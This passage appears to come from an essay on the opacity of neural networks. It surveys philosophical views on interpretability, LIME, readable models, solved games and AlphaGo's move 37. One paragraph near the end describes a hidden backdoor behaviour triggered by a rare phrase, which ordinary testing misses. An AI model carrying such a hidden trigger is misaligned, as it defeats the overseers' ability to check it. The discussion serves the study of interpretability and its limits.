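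The method has limits. Researchers have learned little about rule 30 from it, according to *Empirical Encounters*. A predictable summary of a universal computer also cannot include the output of every program that runs on it, because Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will stop. The summary has to leave something out, possibly what the observer wanted to know.

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", and that people found the laws of nature in such pockets. He doubts only that the pockets in trained networks will match what people care about. For example, training curves are often smooth, but people may learn nothing from them about how a network processes information. Only research on particular networks can test his conclusion, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody can explain trained networks.

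### Concepts without human counterparts

Explaining a system also requires words for what it represents. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) use "representational opacity" for cases where people cannot interpret the representations inside a system. They write that such representations "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and that some may be permanently unknowable.

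In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) sets out Humphreys's later version of the reasoning. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model might choose measurements with a known meaning, such as cortical thickness. A network that constructs its own features may use quantities with no clear meaning in psychiatry. It also tends to spread each feature over many units and use each unit for many features.

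A feature can be spread across several units and still be knowable. Suppose a network represents a person's height h and age a, but one unit's activation is h + a and another's is h − a. Neither unit represents anything a doctor would name. But half the sum of the two activations is h, and half their difference is a, so a researcher who finds this calculation can recover both quantities. Humphreys complains that in large networks people often do not know how to find such a calculation.

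People can learn a concept even if it has no familiar name. The second hidden unit of the two-unit network represents "the excess over one", which English has no single word for, but the phrase is clear. People also acquire new concepts, and researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters some taken from a game-playing program. A feature would be hard to explain if it covered millions of cases with nothing simple in common, so that nobody could define it even in a book. Alvarado and Humphreys leave open whether such features exist.

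Ratti replies to Humphreys differently, arguing that opacity matters only for some goals. He thinks biologists cannot translate a large cancer model into a mechanism, with named parts and known relations between them. But they can use the model to sort tumours into types, and check those types against clinical and laboratory measurements. This reply makes opacity less of a problem, but Ratti still accepts that biologists cannot get the explanation they need for one important purpose.

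### Simple learners and complicated results

Even if developers designed a learning program that they fully understood, it might not stay understandable. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks that somebody could write a fairly short program for intelligence, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Trained language models are already complex, although the procedures that train and run them are fairly simple. If Wyeth is right, understanding the initial program may do little for safety.

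Wyeth adds some mathematics, including Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn complex sequences must be about as complex itself, and the fact that fully compressed data look random. He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A commenter pointed out that in the usual proof the faster programs are faster because they store tables of answers, including answers that no program could work out in general. Such tables have little to do with what a network learns from text. Wyeth himself calls the essay intuitive speculation and does not consider the question settled.

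Another comment on the essay makes the argument without theorems. If the designers' source code contains the fact that tyres are usually black, it must also contain a vast number of similar facts, and it will be horribly complicated because the world is. If it doesn't contain that fact, the code must be a rule for learning such facts. The rule may be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model that people regularly call inscrutable.

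In an August 2025 debate about this dilemma, one participant argued that a large body of knowledge can still be understandable. A learning rule might store what it learns as separate concepts in a known format, each with a known function, even if there were a billion of them. People could then look up a single concept, such as "tyre", without reading the rest. Another participant wanted only a system's values to be readable and accepted that its knowledge of the world would stay messy. A third recommended restricting how systems are built, as engineers do for secure software, so that puzzles like the one about halving and tripling never arise.

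These replies show that the complexity of the world alone does not make a model impossible to understand. But nobody has made the designs they describe work as well as current language models. As another participant observed, programs built from definitions and rules fell behind in the 1990s, and systems with huge numbers of numerical weights have beaten them on nearly every test since.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

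Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to turn that history into a proof. The work is a preprint from March 2026, a form in which researchers circulate papers before or without peer review. It relies on expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s whose builders interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. The proof runs roughly as follows:

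1. Suppose that somebody could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

The term "expert system" changes meaning between the third and fourth steps. In the third, it covers every possible set of readable rules, but the historical evidence for the fourth concerns only the sets that people managed to write. Someone in 1900 could have argued in the same way that no engine-driven aeroplane could carry a pilot in sustained, controlled flight, because every one built by then had failed.

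The proof also has a counterexample. A model's weights, written out with instructions to multiply, add and so on, are a set of rules that matches the model on every input, so these rules cannot be weaker than the model. Cheng could answer that nobody can read so long a list, but then the proof needs a reason to believe that a much shorter list would not work. The failures of the 1980s do not provide one, because they show how little of their knowledge specialists could put into rules.

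Somebody else may be able to discover what specialists cannot explain. Cheng tells the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect skill but cannot put his knowledge into words. Similarly, most cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but an observer can find out that they steer in the direction they are starting to fall.

Cheng also argues that AI systems could not supply the missing explanation. According to Cheng, a model could not explain itself because Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. Gödel instead proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and can be listed by a program, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. His theorem doesn't prevent a program from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have written programs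 that print their own code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, somebody would have to explain the larger system. But students learn from teachers whose brains nobody can explain, and they can check what they learn.

The proof relies on the claim that language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so any description of a network must lose something. But in practice, computers store weights with a limited number of digits. Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to discrete levels and found that it could still perform its task. Mathematics also describes many continuous things exactly, such as circles.

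Even a sound proof that no complete explanation exists would not establish the claim in Cheng's title. A doctor may rely partly on a written table of doses and partly on judgement that nobody can write down. No written account of the doctor's skill is then complete, but the table is still valuable. Cheng accepts that identifying features and circuits in networks has real scientific and safety value. If one of those circuits contributes to something useful that a model does, part of the model's valuable capability already has an explanation.

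## The view that it depends on what must be understood, and for what purpose

Other writers reject the assumption, shared by both views so far, that understanding a network is a single achievement. A network has a training procedure, a finished set of weights, and a relation to the things it makes predictions about, and someone may understand one of these without the others. People also want explanations for different reasons. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time to help whoever is responsible for the decision. On that definition, a network could be opaque to a doctor in an emergency ward but not to a researcher with a year to spend on it.

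### Several meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Its learning algorithm is transparent if people can prove how training will behave, for example that it will always settle on the same solution.

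A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Nobody can work through one with 100,000 inputs, so a small neural network is more simulatable, even though people often say that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. The weights in even a short linear model can be misleading. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

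People also want interpretability for different reasons. If trusting a model means being confident that it is accurate, good test results are enough, and Lipton notes that interpretability would serve no purpose. The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people usually want an interpretation as a means to some other goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they can often reach that goal in other ways. For example, a regulator can compare a lender's approval and error rates for men and women without knowing how its model works. In Krishnan's view, people who talk of a black-box problem have mistaken interpretability, which is one possible solution, for the problem itself.

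Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that terms like "interpretable" can still be used meaningfully. On Fleisher's definition, a model is interpretable to a particular person if that person can understand it well enough. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

A more serious objection to Krishnan is that a test checks only what somebody thought to check. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. Presumably these patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld that treatment from later patients with asthma. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. A tester could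 have exposed the mistake by comparing the predictions for two imaginary patients who differed only in asthma, but would first have had to suspect that the model handled asthma wrongly. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the mistake without suspecting it beforehand.

### The recipe and the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network's goal, architecture and learning rule are far easier to understand than its trained weights. A person can write down the first three in about a page, but may never be able to do so for the weights.

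The page supports some useful predictions. Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so anyone who knows the architecture can predict that a network that recognises a cat on the left will probably recognise it on the right. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. Someone who knows that a network was trained on those pictures can guess that it might call a pumpkin a basketball.

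But it might not, because a network could score equally well on those pictures by using shape. As with the two networks that identified multiples of three, we can't tell from the page which method the network learned.

Looking at a network's weights is sometimes worthwhile. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge which objects in a scene were closer, using pairs of images like those from our two eyes. The network had to work out which points in the two images came from the same point on an object. By tracing the strength and sign of the weights, they found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, instead of the obvious method of using positive weights to detect correct ones. They could not have learned this from the network's goal, architecture and learning rule alone.

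A network with many weights can also still behave simply. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections are so regular that six numbers can describe its state at any moment. This is a favourable case, because most trained networks are not linear. The paper also discusses a hypothetical case in which neuroscientists know every connection in a network, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the network's entire experience. They would still have to decide what counted as understanding the network.

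### Where the opacity comes from

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if an expert cannot say why it generally gives the outputs it does for its inputs, and training-opaque if an expert cannot say how the training data produced its weights.

Søgaard looks for the causes of opacity by taking small models that people already understand and adding one suspected cause at a time. One of his models is a decision tree, a series of if-then tests. It checks an object's colour and shape, and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. No linear model can do this, yet the tree is easy to follow, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity. Continuous quantities don't cause it either, since a tree that tests whether someone is taller than five feet is equally clear. Internal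 variables that stand for combinations of inputs don't cause it either, since people have no trouble understanding mass, which is the product of volume and density.

No reader, however, could follow a tree with a million nested questions, and Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity. Training-opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches of examples whose order affects the result. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order.

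Critics could object that the properties might cause opacity in combination. Søgaard replies that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties, and suggests that there may be none. But Wolfram's three-colour automaton looks like a counterexample, because its rule has only 27 entries and Wolfram still could not see how it worked. Søgaard could answer that the size of the whole computation matters, including every cell at every step, but then counting a model's weights would not be enough to tell how opaque it is.

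Søgaard's practical advice is to treat explanation as a kind of summary. Removing 19 of every 20 weights from a network with a million leaves 50,000, which is still far too many to read. A summary that people can read has to lose more, and Søgaard proposes choosing the simpler model that minimises

(disagreement with the original's outputs) + λ × (number of weights in the simpler model)

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra weight. An engineer looking for a rare fault might choose a small λ and accept a long summary, while a patient might prefer a large λ and a shorter summary. But the formula compares only outputs, so the best-scoring summary may be accurate but not faithful.

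### Learning about the world from a model

Scientists often care about a model only as a means of understanding something else, such as a disease or a society. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the model's opacity is then not the main obstacle. She starts with a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin moves to an empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated.

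Nobody needs to know the order in which the coins moved to learn from this model that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city. Whether they did so in any real city is a separate question, which researchers did not test until many years later. Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is meant to explain.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

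- One detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may therefore have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.
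- A third network saw photographs of a gay man and a straight man from dating sites and picked out the gay man 91% of the time, given five photographs of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb.

Sullivan concludes that we can learn more from some of the networks than from others because the evidence linking them to the world differs. This is convincing for the third network, since even a complete description of its weights would not show what causes sexual orientation.

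But judging the link requires some knowledge of the model. Researchers had to find out that the third network used grooming before they could object to it. Sullivan accepts that people learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. She thinks they also need a general idea of which features it uses. In her view, they can get this from tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. And if the skin-cancer network relied on a sign of cancer that doctors didn't know, they could not learn it until somebody worked out what it was. Sullivan's argument shows that scientists can do without many details of a model, but they may still need to look inside it.

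In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), Sullivan adds that the amount of transparency needed depends on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis inductive risk. Where it is greater, she argues, scientists need stronger outside evidence for a model and also more transparency about how it draws its conclusions. The skin-cancer network learned mainly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin, where a mistake could be fatal. The pneumonia model suggests that more tests alone may not be enough when the stakes are high, because its testers needed to know what to test for.

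### Explaining one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan usually doesn't need to understand the bank's whole model. Lipton mentions that such a person may want to challenge a false premise or make a stronger application next time. Both require knowing which facts mattered in this case. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is meant to identify them by fitting a simple model around a single input.

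Take the two-unit network from the first section, and suppose that we cannot see its formula. It gives 0.8 for the input (0.5, 0.3), and we want to know why. LIME makes up similar inputs and runs the network on them:

| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

LIME then finds the linear formula that best fits these outputs, giving more weight to samples near the original. If all five samples counted equally, the formula would be about 0.19 + 0.67x₁ + 0.67x₂. The explanation would be that both inputs raised the output equally.

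This is true near (0.5, 0.3), but the numbers depend on how far the samples are from the original. With changes of 0.1 instead of 0.3, both multipliers are exactly 1. Around (0.9, 0.8), the same small changes make both multipliers −1, so LIME would report that both inputs lower the output. Around (0.5, 0.5), both multipliers are 0, as if neither input mattered, although changing either one lowers the output. The formula fits badly there, and LIME warns users when it cannot find a good fit. Lipton complains that nobody has defined a correct explanation precisely enough to say which settings are right.

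None of these formulas contains a count or an excess. This is the basis of what Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection. The simple model computes something different from the original and sometimes produces a different output, so critics say it gives people only the impression of understanding. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call this "ersatz understanding".

Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they rule out real understanding, because scientific models are often false in similar ways. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Someone who knows the law can still understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The false assumptions make the law simpler and show which details can be ignored. Fleisher thinks LIME does the same when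 it sets the influence of minor features to zero. In his example, LIME showed that a network that could tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background, which was enough to show that the network would fail on other pictures.

This answers the claim that a simplified account can never explain a network, but it does not show that any particular LIME explanation is good. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, whereas a loan applicant does not know how far to trust a LIME formula. Fleisher admits that methods like LIME often identify different features as most important to the same decision.

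Unlike the stand-in that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS, LIME can change one fact and keep the others fixed, which helps to show whether a model responds to race itself or only to facts correlated with it. But a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial cases this generates. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model could discriminate against real people while appearing fair on LIME's artificial cases.

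Human decision-makers are also opaque. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. If she diagnoses another patient with bushy eyebrows, neither he nor Mary may be able to tell whether they influenced her. Søgaard points out that a network's calculations could at least be printed out. This is a fair reason not to always demand more of networks than of doctors. But a hospital chain may use the same network everywhere, and any bias in it would then affect far more patients than Mary's would.

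### Models that are readable from the start

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using models that people can understand without a separate explanation, instead of black boxes. An explanation that always agreed with a black-box model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees may be wrong about the case at issue.

Rudin denies that simple models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Her claim is most plausible for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past offences. She argues that simple rules and scoring systems often do as well as complicated models on such data after it has been carefully prepared. The three rules that matched COMPAS are one example. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

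The claim is harder to extend to images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels will not recognise a tumour. Rudin's example from computer vision is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures and shows the user which ones match. The user can see the matches, but ordinary layers of learned weights still determine what counts as similar. Fleisher notes that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for neural networks in image recognition, games and translation.

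Rudin's advice is therefore strong for a court or a bank that works from a table of records. The choice is harder for a hospital that can detect more tumours with an opaque network, and Lipton warns that insisting on transparency there could hinder improvements in health care.

### Matching the understanding to the purpose

Some purposes require very little understanding of a network. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how to do something, as distinct from knowing the reasons behind it. Neural networks provide the first kind of knowledge but generally not the second. Knowing how may be enough for someone who only wants good predictions on familiar kinds of cases.

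Ruling out hidden behaviour requires much more. Suppose a model works normally unless a particular rare phrase appears in its input. Ordinary tests will probably miss the phrase, and LIME will not reveal it by making small changes to inputs that are very unlike it. Knowing the goal, architecture and learning rule doesn't help either, because they are the same for a model without the hidden behaviour. Ruling it out requires conclusions about untested inputs, and for a large model these probably require an account of its inner procedure. For this purpose, it still matters whether such an account exists and whether anyone can find it.

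| Purpose | What a person needs to understand |
|---|---|
| Predict outputs | How well the model has done on similar cases |
| Debug the model | Which features cause its mistakes, and what happens when they change |
| Contest a decision | Which facts decided this case, and what change would have altered the result |
| Learn science | Which general features the model uses, and what evidence links them to the world |
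| Rule out hidden behaviour | Enough of the inner procedure to draw conclusions about untried inputs |

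## What a complete record would show in a deterministic game

Nim, checkers, chess and Go have exact rules, no element of chance and no hidden information, so they are a good test of whether full transparency would make a black box understandable. An observer can record every position and every move. If the player is a program, the observer can also record each step of its arithmetic and, if it was trained, each change training made to its weights.

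Suppose such a program makes a strong and surprising move. Someone who asks for an explanation may be asking any of these questions:

- Why does the move win?
- What procedure did the program use to choose it?
- Why did training produce that procedure?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. A chess teacher can prove that a pupil's move forces checkmate without knowing how the pupil found it. A programmer can know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still not know whether the moves are any good.

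### Nim by table and by rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 counters.

Anyone can find the winner by working backwards from the end of the game, a method called backward induction. A player who faces an empty table has already lost. Any other position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if no move does. A single heap is won, because the player can take all of it. Two heaps of 1 are lost, because the only move leaves the opponent a single heap. Heaps of 1 and 2 are won, because the player can leave two heaps of 1.

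A game that starts from 3, 4 and 5 has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible positions, since a heap of 3 can have four sizes, including zero, and so on. Backward induction sorts them into 102 won positions and 18 lost ones. If we ignore the order of the heaps and leave out the empty table, the lost positions are these:

1, 1; 2, 2; 3, 3; 4, 4; 1, 2, 3; and 1, 4, 5.

A player with this list can win from 3, 4, 5 by taking two counters from the first heap, which leaves 1, 4, 5. None of the other eleven opening moves wins. A reader can prove this from the full table by checking every reply and every answer to it. But the table doesn't show what 1, 4, 5 has in common with 1, 2, 3, and it is no help with heaps of 30, 40 and 50, which need a new table of 64,821 positions.

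Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, replaced all such tables with one rule. It starts by writing each heap in binary:

| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combination | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of ones. Programmers call this operation exclusive-or. Here the result is 010, or 2. Bouton proved that the player to move loses against correct play if the result is zero, and can win otherwise. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 changes its row from 011 to 001, which makes the result 000.

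His proof also shows why the rule works. A move changes the digits of only one heap, so if every column had an even number of ones before the move, at least one has an odd number afterwards, and a player who faces zero cannot leave zero. A player who faces any other combination can leave zero by finding the leftmost column with an odd number of ones, choosing a heap with a 1 in that column, changing that 1 to 0, and setting the digits to its right so that every column has an even number of ones. This makes the heap smaller, because a binary digit is worth more than all the digits to its right put together. The empty table has a combination of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes the last counter.

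With the rule, it takes a minute to find that the winning move from heaps of 30, 40 and 50 is to take four counters from the heap of 30. The rule also needs only a small change for a popular version in which whoever takes the last counter loses, while someone with a table would have to fill it in again from the beginning. Bouton changed only the rule for the end of the game. When the old rule would leave only heaps of one counter, or no heaps at all, the player must leave an odd number of one-counter heaps instead of an even number.

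Paul More had described this version to Bouton in 1899, along with a method of play equivalent to Bouton's. He could not prove that the method worked, so he knew which moves won but not why.

Bouton's rule explains the game, but not how any particular player chooses moves. As with the two networks that identified multiples of three, a program could play equally well using either the rule or a large enough table, and an observer would have to look inside the program to find out which one it used.

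Simple rules do not guarantee that anyone will find such a short theory. In Grundy's game, players take turns splitting a heap into two unequal heaps, and the player who cannot move loses. The sizes of single heaps from which the player to move will lose against perfect play begin 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 20, 23, 26. Computers have extended the table behind this list to billions of entries, but nobody has found a rule like Bouton's for it or proved that none exists.

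### Solved games without a summary

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels at which a game can be solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved if people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it, weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves it from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know the result from every position that can arise. None of these levels requires an explanation that a person could remember.

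Connect Four has a partial one. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six squares high, and the first to get four in a line wins. Schaeffer and colleagues put its size at about 10¹⁴ positions. Victor Allis, one of two people who solved the game in 1988, gave his program nine strategic rules. The simplest relies on the even height of the columns. If the second player always drops a disc on top of the first player's last one, the second player gets every square in rows 2, 4 and 6. The colours then alternate in each column, so the first player cannot make a vertical line. A diagonal line is also impossible for the first player, because any diagonal of four crosses two even rows. The first player can still win with a horizontal line in row 1, 3 or 5.

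The first player can fill four neighbouring squares in the bottom row one move before the second player completes the line above them. Allis's program therefore had to combine its rules with a search through many positions, and it proved that the first player wins by starting in the centre column. A person can learn these rules and understand why many positions are safe, but the full proof depends on the search.

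Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved it, proving that the game is a draw with perfect play. They ran dozens of computers almost continuously from 1989. Working backwards, they found the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led to these positions. The stored proof has about 10⁷ positions, each of which stands for a search of roughly another 10⁷, so the calculation covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million positions in the game.

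Most of this reduction came from skipping positions that could not affect the result. To prove that White can at least draw after a given opening move, for example, the computers needed only one good reply and could ignore White's other replies. The rest was still far too long to read. The team also compressed the table of 39 trillion results into 237 gigabytes, or about one binary digit for every twenty positions. The results must therefore contain a lot of regularity, but as with the zip file that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, the compressed version is no easier to understand.

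Top players had long expected the draw because so many of their own games ended that way, and the proof made it certain. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, took the proof as evidence of the power of checking outcomes one by one. But Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, notes that if someone asked why a move was wrong, Schaeffer's program Chinook could only answer "there's a better move".

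Chess endgames have been even harder to summarize. Computers have produced complete tables for positions with up to seven pieces, and in some of those positions the fastest forced win takes more than 500 moves. Strong players can make little sense of most of the moves in these wins, although every move is provably correct.

Experts who studied the table for a smaller ending learned only part of how to win it. For over a century, chess books taught that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by taking up a certain formation near a corner. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, in at most 66 moves. Specialists learned from the table how to break up the old formation, and they could describe the broad stages of the win. But they found no rules that would let a player choose the moves in the long middle stage without the table.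 Experts learned more from other endings, and the grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of practical advice based on such tables.

The record shows which moves win in every position of these endings, but people still have no short explanation of why they win. One may still exist. Before the winning rule for Nim was published in 1901, someone with a large table of the game's winning moves would also have lacked a short explanation.

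### AlphaGo's search and its judgement

A table of every position in Go would be too large to build. Each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, although the rules forbid some of them. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016.

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes how AlphaGo worked. One neural network, the policy network, picked out a few promising moves in a position. Another, the value network, estimated the probability of winning from a position. A search used both networks to explore possible continuations. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from 160,000 games, and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned from 30 million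 self-play positions.

The search is fairly easy to read, because a programmer can print the lines of play AlphaGo considered and a Go player can follow them on a board. But these lines usually stop long before the end of the game, and how good they look depends on the value network's estimates. Each estimate is a number that the network calculates from the whole board, using weights adjusted in training on an enormous number of positions, and nobody could follow that calculation as an argument about Go.

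On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage, and some commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous. Its developers checked the program's records and reported that the network trained on human games had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

The records partly explain the choice. The search examined the move despite its low initial probability and found that the positions after it received good estimates, so AlphaGo was not imitating its human examples. The records don't explain in terms of Go why those positions received good estimates.

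Professionals have since suggested reasons why the move was good, such as its influence on the centre of the board. These reasons may be correct even if nothing like them played a part in the program's choice. They also don't prove that the move was good. Nobody has solved Go on a full board, so nobody knows whether AlphaGo could have forced a win before or after move 37.

A programmer could have AlphaGo display a few lines of play that agree with its estimate as the justification for a move. This might convince a Go player, but it would not be a faithful explanation, because the estimate did not come from those few lines. Relying more on the search, which people can read, would not solve the problem either. According to Scientific American, this kind of search was not enough on its own to compete at world-class level.

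Older programs were easier to inspect, but they did not always give better explanations. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with a weighted sum of 8,000 features that people had designed. Epstein suggests that its programmers could have made it answer a question about a move by listing all 8,000 features and their weights. A chess player could understand individual items on that list and still not see why the total was higher for one move than another.

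### A log of every game and every weight

If DeepMind had kept a complete record of the training, it would contain the random starting weights, the human games, every self-play game, the order in which the networks received the positions, every random draw, and the value of each weight before and after each adjustment. An engineer could then replay the entire training using software that rounds numbers the same way every time.

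The log's evidence about why move 37 wins would be statistical. It would include many games in which similar positions led to victory, which would help explain why the value network rated such positions highly. But AlphaGo won those games against versions of itself, which may have shared its weaknesses.

The log would add little to what the final weights show about how AlphaGo chose the move. The weights already give the complete arithmetic, but not the procedure. At most, a part of the network may be easier to notice as it develops.

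The log is most useful for investigating why training produced this network, because it lists every cause in order. An engineer could find the adjustments after which the estimate for a certain kind of position rose, remove the games behind them, and rerun the training to see whether the estimate still rose. Each rerun would answer a specific causal question. But a list of millions of adjustments is no shorter or more familiar than what it is meant to explain.

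Some facts about training do explain a system's behavior briefly, without a log. Scientific American notes that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty. DeepMind rewarded it for winning, whatever the margin, which explains the choice. Such a fact would fit on the single page that Lillicrap and Kording thought a person could write about a network.

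Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that full access to the learning process leaves it opaque. They are concerned with networks that learn from labelled examples, and by learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the effects that this produces. They attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems such as the weather or an ant colony:

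- Small differences at the start can have large effects. In one experiment that they cite, a network learned its task when its random starting weights came from one bell curve, and failed when they came from another that differed in a single parameter.
- Training involves feedback. The adjustment to each weight depends on the current values of the other weights, and then affects their next adjustments.
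- The result depends on context, meaning the training data and their order. Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

A model with two weights is enough to show how these properties work. Let its output be w₁ × w₂ × the input, and train it on a single example in which the input and the correct answer are both 1. If training reduces the squared error, (1 − w₁w₂)², in steps of a typical size, then each step makes these changes:

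change in w₁ = 0.2 × (1 − w₁w₂) × w₂

change in w₂ = 0.2 × (1 − w₁w₂) × w₁

| Starting weights | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.25 and 0.80 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| −0.01 and 0 | −1.00 and −1.00 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The weights feed back on each other, because each appears in the formula for the other. A difference of 0.02 at the start determines whether both end up positive or negative. The data matter too, since a correct answer of −1 would give the weights opposite signs. Yet the model is not opaque, because we can use the formulas to explain every row of the table, including the last, where both changes are zero and training never starts. So the three properties are not enough to make learning opaque. Stein and Raidl claim only that the properties contribute to opacity, and they probably do so mainly when there are far too many weights for anyone to follow.

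Stein and Raidl's comparison with natural systems also shows the value of a log. A weather forecaster never knows the exact state of the air, so small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. An engineer with the log has no such errors. Stein and Raidl accept this, and say that the learning algorithm describes with full accuracy how the weights change. But they think the engineer still lacks pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate the general character of a result without doing the exact calculation. Practitioners often have to guess which starting weights will work and then try them. They learn from repeated experiments, which have the usual weaknesses, including tests biased towards the result researchers hope for and findings that others cannot reproduce.

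This is a convincing argument that access is not understanding. Stein and Raidl's conclusion that learning opacity is not a matter of "cognitive limitation" is less convincing, because pragmatic understanding depends on the observer, and a being that could do the exact calculation in its head might not need such understanding. The altered image is also a weaker example than it looks. People could not see the change, but Koh and Liang had designed it by calculating how training images influence the network's answers. Stein and Raidl say only that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and they suggest looking for coarser descriptions of training that ignore individual weights.

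Self-play adds a feedback loop. AlphaGo's network chose the moves in games it later trained on, so an early bias toward one style of play could affect the data it learned from. The log would record every pass through that loop, but an engineer would still have to work out which passes mattered.

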